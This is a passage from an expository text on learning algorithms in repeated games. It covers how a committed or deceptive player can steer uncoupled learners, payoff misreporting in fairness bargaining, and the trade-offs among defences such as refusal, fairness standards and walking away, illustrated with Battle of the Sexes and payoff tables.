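The second answer seems more convincing when row could have alternated and chose not to. If row can't do anything else, it is hard to say that row is exploiting column, although somebody who built row that way may be doing so.

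### Why players would not keep such a rule

A stubborn partner can lead a learner easily, and Schipper (2021) proves in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* that players have no incentive to keep using a large class of learning rules. These rules are uncoupled, so they use the history of play and the player's own payoffs but ignore the partner's payoffs. When both players follow them, they also reach a Nash equilibrium in every finite game that has a pure one.

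The proof uses two games that differ only in what row earns from high output.

| | Column: low output | Column: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: normal output, both games** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Row: high output, first game** | 17, 7 | 14, 6 |
| **Row: high output, second game** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

In the first game, high output is better for row whatever column does. Column's best reply is low output, so row gets 17 and column gets 7. In the second game, normal output is always better for row and column also chooses normal output, so each gets 13.

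Column's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule can distinguish them only by how row plays. In the second game, row can therefore act as if it were playing the first. Column's rule must then settle on low output, as it would in the first game. Row earns 15 instead of 13, and column earns 7 instead of 13.

The same thing happens in Battle of the Sexes. Schipper describes a rule by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a player repeats its action if each player took the same action in both of the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Two players who follow this rule in the running example are equally likely to end up on either match, so each can expect 1.5 a round in the long run. If row always plays A instead, column chooses at random until it has played A twice in a row, and then keeps playing A. Row goes through three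 mismatches on average before column settles on A, and earns 2 in every round after that.

Schipper then lets players choose their learning rules before they know which game they will play. A rule passes the test if neither player could raise its long-run payoff, averaged over all games, by switching to another rule while the partner keeps this one. No uncoupled rule that always leads to equilibrium passes this test, because a player who switches to teaching can get at least its Stackelberg value on average, which is more than it gets by learning. The result holds even if all the games have two players with two actions each. It assumes that players care only about the long run or are very patient, so early mismatches have almost no effect on how they value their payoffs.

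The teacher may not need to know the learner's payoffs either. Suppose the learner responds only to a fixed number of past rounds. The teacher can pretend to have one set of preferences for a long time, then another, and note how the learner responds to each. It then returns to the pretence that gave it the highest payoff. The learner has forgotten the earlier tests by then, but the teacher must remember them, so it needs a longer memory than the learner.

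The theorem need not hold for a rule that uses the partner's payoffs. For example, a program could compute one equilibrium from the payoff table and always play its part in that equilibrium. No partner can teach this program to play differently, but it is then another committed player and will never match a partner committed to the other equilibrium. Schipper also finds suitable uncoupled rules for games in which one outcome is best for both players, such as the assurance game, where nobody gains by misleading a partner.

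### One deviant in a group that maximises the total

Each turbine in a wind farm slows the wind for the turbines behind it, so a farm may produce more if some turbines run below full power. Engineers would like every turbine to follow a rule that leads the group to the highest total output, even though each turbine knows only its own actions and results. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines what happens to such a rule when one member of the group doesn't follow it.

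Under the rule, each player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its action and very rarely experiments. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. A discontent player with a payoff of *u* becomes content again with probability

*ε* to the power *b*(1 − *u*),

where *ε* is a small number, *b* is at most 1, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Players therefore settle more readily when they are doing well. If everyone uses the same *b* and *ε* is small enough, the group spends nearly all its time at outcomes with the highest total payoff.

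In the running example, the two matches tie because each has a total payoff of 3. Dividing the payoffs by 2.5 to apply the rule gives one player 0.8 and the other 0.4 at each match. Both players have to become content for a match to last. If both use *b* = 1/2, their exponents add up to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 at either match, so the pair spends half its time at each.

If row uses *b* = 1 while column stays at 1/2, row becomes much pickier about B but only a little pickier about A. The exponents add up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 at A and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 at B. With *ε* = 0.001, the pair spends about four times as long matched on A as on B, and B's share shrinks towards zero as *ε* gets smaller.

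Shah and Marden prove that the group now maximises a weighted total, in which the deviant's payoff is weighted by its own *b* divided by everyone else's. If row's payoff has weight *w*, matching on A scores 2*w* + 1 and matching on B scores *w* + 2, so any weight above 1 selects A. In their example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets nothing. The deviant's weight must exceed 5/3 for the group to settle on the deviant's favourite outcome, defecting alone.

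A deviant can't raise its weight this way if the others already use *b* = 1, the highest value allowed. But it can switch to a different rule that makes it repeatedly become discontent at every outcome except its favourite. Shah and Marden show that this always gets the deviant its highest payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deviant gets 0.8 and its partner gets 0.

Shah and Marden prove that no rule can prevent this if it uses only a player's own actions and payoffs and leads to the highest total in all the games they consider. In their proof, which resembles Schipper's pretence, the deviant follows the group's rule but feeds it false payoffs. In the running example, row could enter 0.5 whenever it gets 1. The total then appears to be 3 at A and 2.5 at B, so the rule selects A. Column cannot notice this because it sees only its own payoffs.

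A deviant that simply gets stuck on one action, such as a jammed turbine, can also do a lot of damage. Shah and Marden fix the third player's action in a three-player game. The second player then can't affect the first player's payoff, so the first learns to take an extra 0.1, which lowers the second's payoff from 0.9 to 0.1.

### Capping what the other player can gain

No-swap-regret rules protect a learner from the switching plans described earlier, but they don't help in the running example, where row gets its Stackelberg value of 2 by always playing A.

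Protection also requires more computation in more complex settings. Collina and colleagues consider sellers who use learning programs on a marketplace whose owner can change the rules. Even if every seller's program has no swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group, because they choose independently. Collina and colleagues design programs that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but the programs must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that no fast alternative exists unless Nash equilibria can be computed quickly in general, which few computer scientists expect.

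Budgets cause a different problem, because money a bidder spends now is not available later. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), one method can ordinarily give a learner both low regret and protection from manipulation. With budgets, a learner can no longer guarantee low regret, and the method that prevents manipulation no longer produces low regret.

Another approach is to look for a Pareto-optimal rule. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, the learner commits to a rule and the opponent then plays as profitably as it can against that rule. A rule is Pareto-optimal if there is no other rule with which the learner would do at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some.

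Every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, but in some games multiplicative weights is not. In the running example both are, because a no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret. But always playing B is also Pareto-optimal for column. It earns column 2 from an opponent who would rather match on B than not match, and any rule that leads to different results does worse against at least one opponent. So Pareto-optimality doesn't determine whether column should give in or hold out.

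The paper also shows how to add an offer to a learning rule. The learner follows an agreed schedule as long as its opponent does, and otherwise goes back to its original rule. Column could offer to alternate. But if column's original rule is a no-regret rule, row can depart from the schedule, play A until column gives in, and then earn 2 a round instead of the 1.5 from alternating.

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* shows that any offer added to a no-regret rule must still let row get its Stackelberg value, so a cleverer offer would not solve this. That value is 2 here, and row gets it only when both players choose A. If column wants row to accept less, it has to use a rule that would sometimes leave column with regret.

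### Refusing unequal terms

Column can insist on alternation by alternating no matter what row does. A row player who understands this has no reason to hold out, but if row keeps playing A anyway, column earns only half of what it would get by giving way.

The fairness rule from the discussion of commitment races gives up less payoff. A column player who applies it to each round separately alternates for as long as row does. If row insists on A, column matches in just under three-quarters of rounds.

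Column could also always play B, which leads to a war of attrition if row can hold out too.

DiGiovanni and Tewari's program has a separate method for each of several kinds of partner and searches for the one that suits the partner it faces. If it finds evidence that the partner is exploiting it, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair solution. It can therefore stay flexible with partners who aren't trying to exploit it.

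### Agreeing on what is fair

Refusal is harder when the game is less symmetric. Stastny and colleagues use a version in which one match gives the players 4 and 1 and the other gives them 2 each. The first match has the higher total, the second is more equal, and a coin toss between them maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs. So two players could each refuse an outcome that the other sincerely thinks is fair.

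Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA agents, which take their partner's learning into account, on this game and on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents from separate training runs cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but often failed to coordinate in this game, because different runs had settled on different matches. Each agent had learned to coordinate with its training partner and then treated the result as fixed.

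One remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable standards of fairness. The agent starts with one standard and picks again from the list if its partner seems to be following another. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as defection. In experiments with this method, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

A longer list of standards is also a weakness, because an agent that accepts either the higher total or the more equal outcome will end up with the more equal one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. The player with the shorter list gets its preferred outcome, much as the player with fewer options does in Battle of the Sexes. The loss is limited, because a partner can push the agent only as far as the least favourable standard on its list.

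An agent also needs to know its partner's payoffs to judge what is fair, and the partner may lie about them. Suppose column agrees to whatever mixture of the two matches gives both players equal payoffs. If row reports half its true payoff for every outcome, it appears to get 1 from matching on A and 0.5 from matching on B. Column will then agree to match on A in every round, because that seems to be the only way to give both players equal payoffs.

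This lie does not change which mixture maximises the product of payoffs, since halving row's payoffs halves every product. But row can instead falsely claim that matching on B is worth nothing to it. The best mixture is then to match on A every time.

### Leaving, and how the defences compare

Column may also be able to leave and get a payoff elsewhere. If that payoff is more than 1 a round, column should leave any row player who insists on A, and row gains nothing by insisting. If it is only 0.8, column gets 0.2 a round less by leaving than by giving way, but it would lose even more by alternating with a row player who never alternates.

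The table compares these policies in the running example. The second column assumes that the row player knows the column player's policy and does whatever is best for itself. For the last policy, it also assumes that the row player would rather alternate than lose its partner. A policy earns the column player more on average than giving way only if the probability that the row player can't change is below the value in the final column.

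| Column's policy | Column earns if row can adapt | Column earns if row can't change | Row earns by always playing A | Chance that row can't change must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Alternate, but match a row player who insists 75% of the time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Alternate, but match a row player who insists 60% of the time | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 56% |
| Alternate whatever row does | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
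| Always play B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Alternate, but leave for 0.8 if row insists | 1.5 | 0.8 | whatever it can get alone | 71% |

If the column player thinks there is a 60% chance that the row player is stuck on A, the column player should give way unless it can leave or use the 75% rule.

### What the other side can notice

Row can respond to a defence only if it can tell that insisting earns it less than alternating. If column matches an insisting row player 74.5% of the time, row averages 1.49 from insisting and 1.5 from alternating. Because row gets either 2 or nothing in each round when it insists, it would need about 30,000 rounds to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. If column matched only 60% of the time, row would need about 43 rounds. Column therefore has to choose between a defence that sacrifices little of its own payoff but that row may never notice, and one that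 sacrifices more but that row will notice.

Row also has to be able to learn what column is trying to teach. If column alternates against a row player that uses fictitious play, row sees A half the time. Row's best reply is A whenever it expects A more than a third of the time, so it will always play A, and column will get 0.5 a round. The 75% and 60% rules fail for the same reason. Column can get this row player to stop playing A only by playing A less than a third of the time, but row then plays B instead of alternating. Littman and Stone's Godfather strategy had a similar problem with learners that could not connect a punishment with their own earlier move.

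If row can't change, column can't get more than 1 in any round, and every defence except leaving for something better lowers its payoff. Even then, someone else may be able to respond to column's refusals. For example, a company might leave its bargaining program unchanged for months and replace it only if its earnings are poor. Column then has to keep refusing until the company's earnings suffer noticeably, which lowers column's own payoff in the meantime, and a later partner may benefit instead.
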